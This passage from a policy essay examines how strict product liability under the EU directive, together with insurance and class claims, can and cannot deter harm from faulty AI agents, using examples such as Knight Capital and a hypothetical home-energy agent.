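Insurers are especially wary of a fault in one widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. They can pay for a fire because few of their customers' buildings burn on the same day, but a bad update can reach every customer within an hour. Private insurance may therefore work for ordinary accidents but leave the losses from the largest ones to the developer, the victims or the state. The EU directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but not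 until December 2030.

### What the threat of paying can change

Liability can influence a company's decisions before an AI system starts work, but only if its managers expect that the company would have to pay for harm later. The company may add a spending cap, test for longer, keep an agent away from private files or decide not to release it. It may also install a stop button if it expects the button to save more in damages than it costs.

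Strict liability cannot stop an act already under way. An agent making 50 wrong changes a second will not slow down because its developer may be sued, perhaps three years later. Money also cannot make up for some harms, such as death.

A company may fail to prevent mistakes even when it bears their full cost. Knight Capital was trading with its own money, which gave it as strong an incentive as any court could have provided, but it still did not enforce its position limit. Proper enforcement of the SEC's rule on automatic limits would have done more good than the prospect of a larger loss.

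Once a product is in use, strict liability works only if victims make claims and companies pay. Suppose a faulty home-energy agent damages appliances in 100,000 homes, at an average cost of €40. The total harm is €4 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over €40. The directive lets someone bring claims on behalf of a group, which could make the developer pay for much more of the harm. But if the developer is a new company with €500,000 in the bank, each household would get at most €5.

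Courts decide how safe a product had to be, usually long after its maker designed it. Claimants look for faults only after someone has been hurt, but they give liability an advantage over most other controls on AI. They do not work for the company or depend on it for fees, they have a financial reason to find faults, and they can use a court order to obtain evidence that the company would rather keep private.

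EU countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts in these cases, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. Developers will gradually learn from these judgments what courts expect of an AI system, but by then the systems involved may be several generations old.
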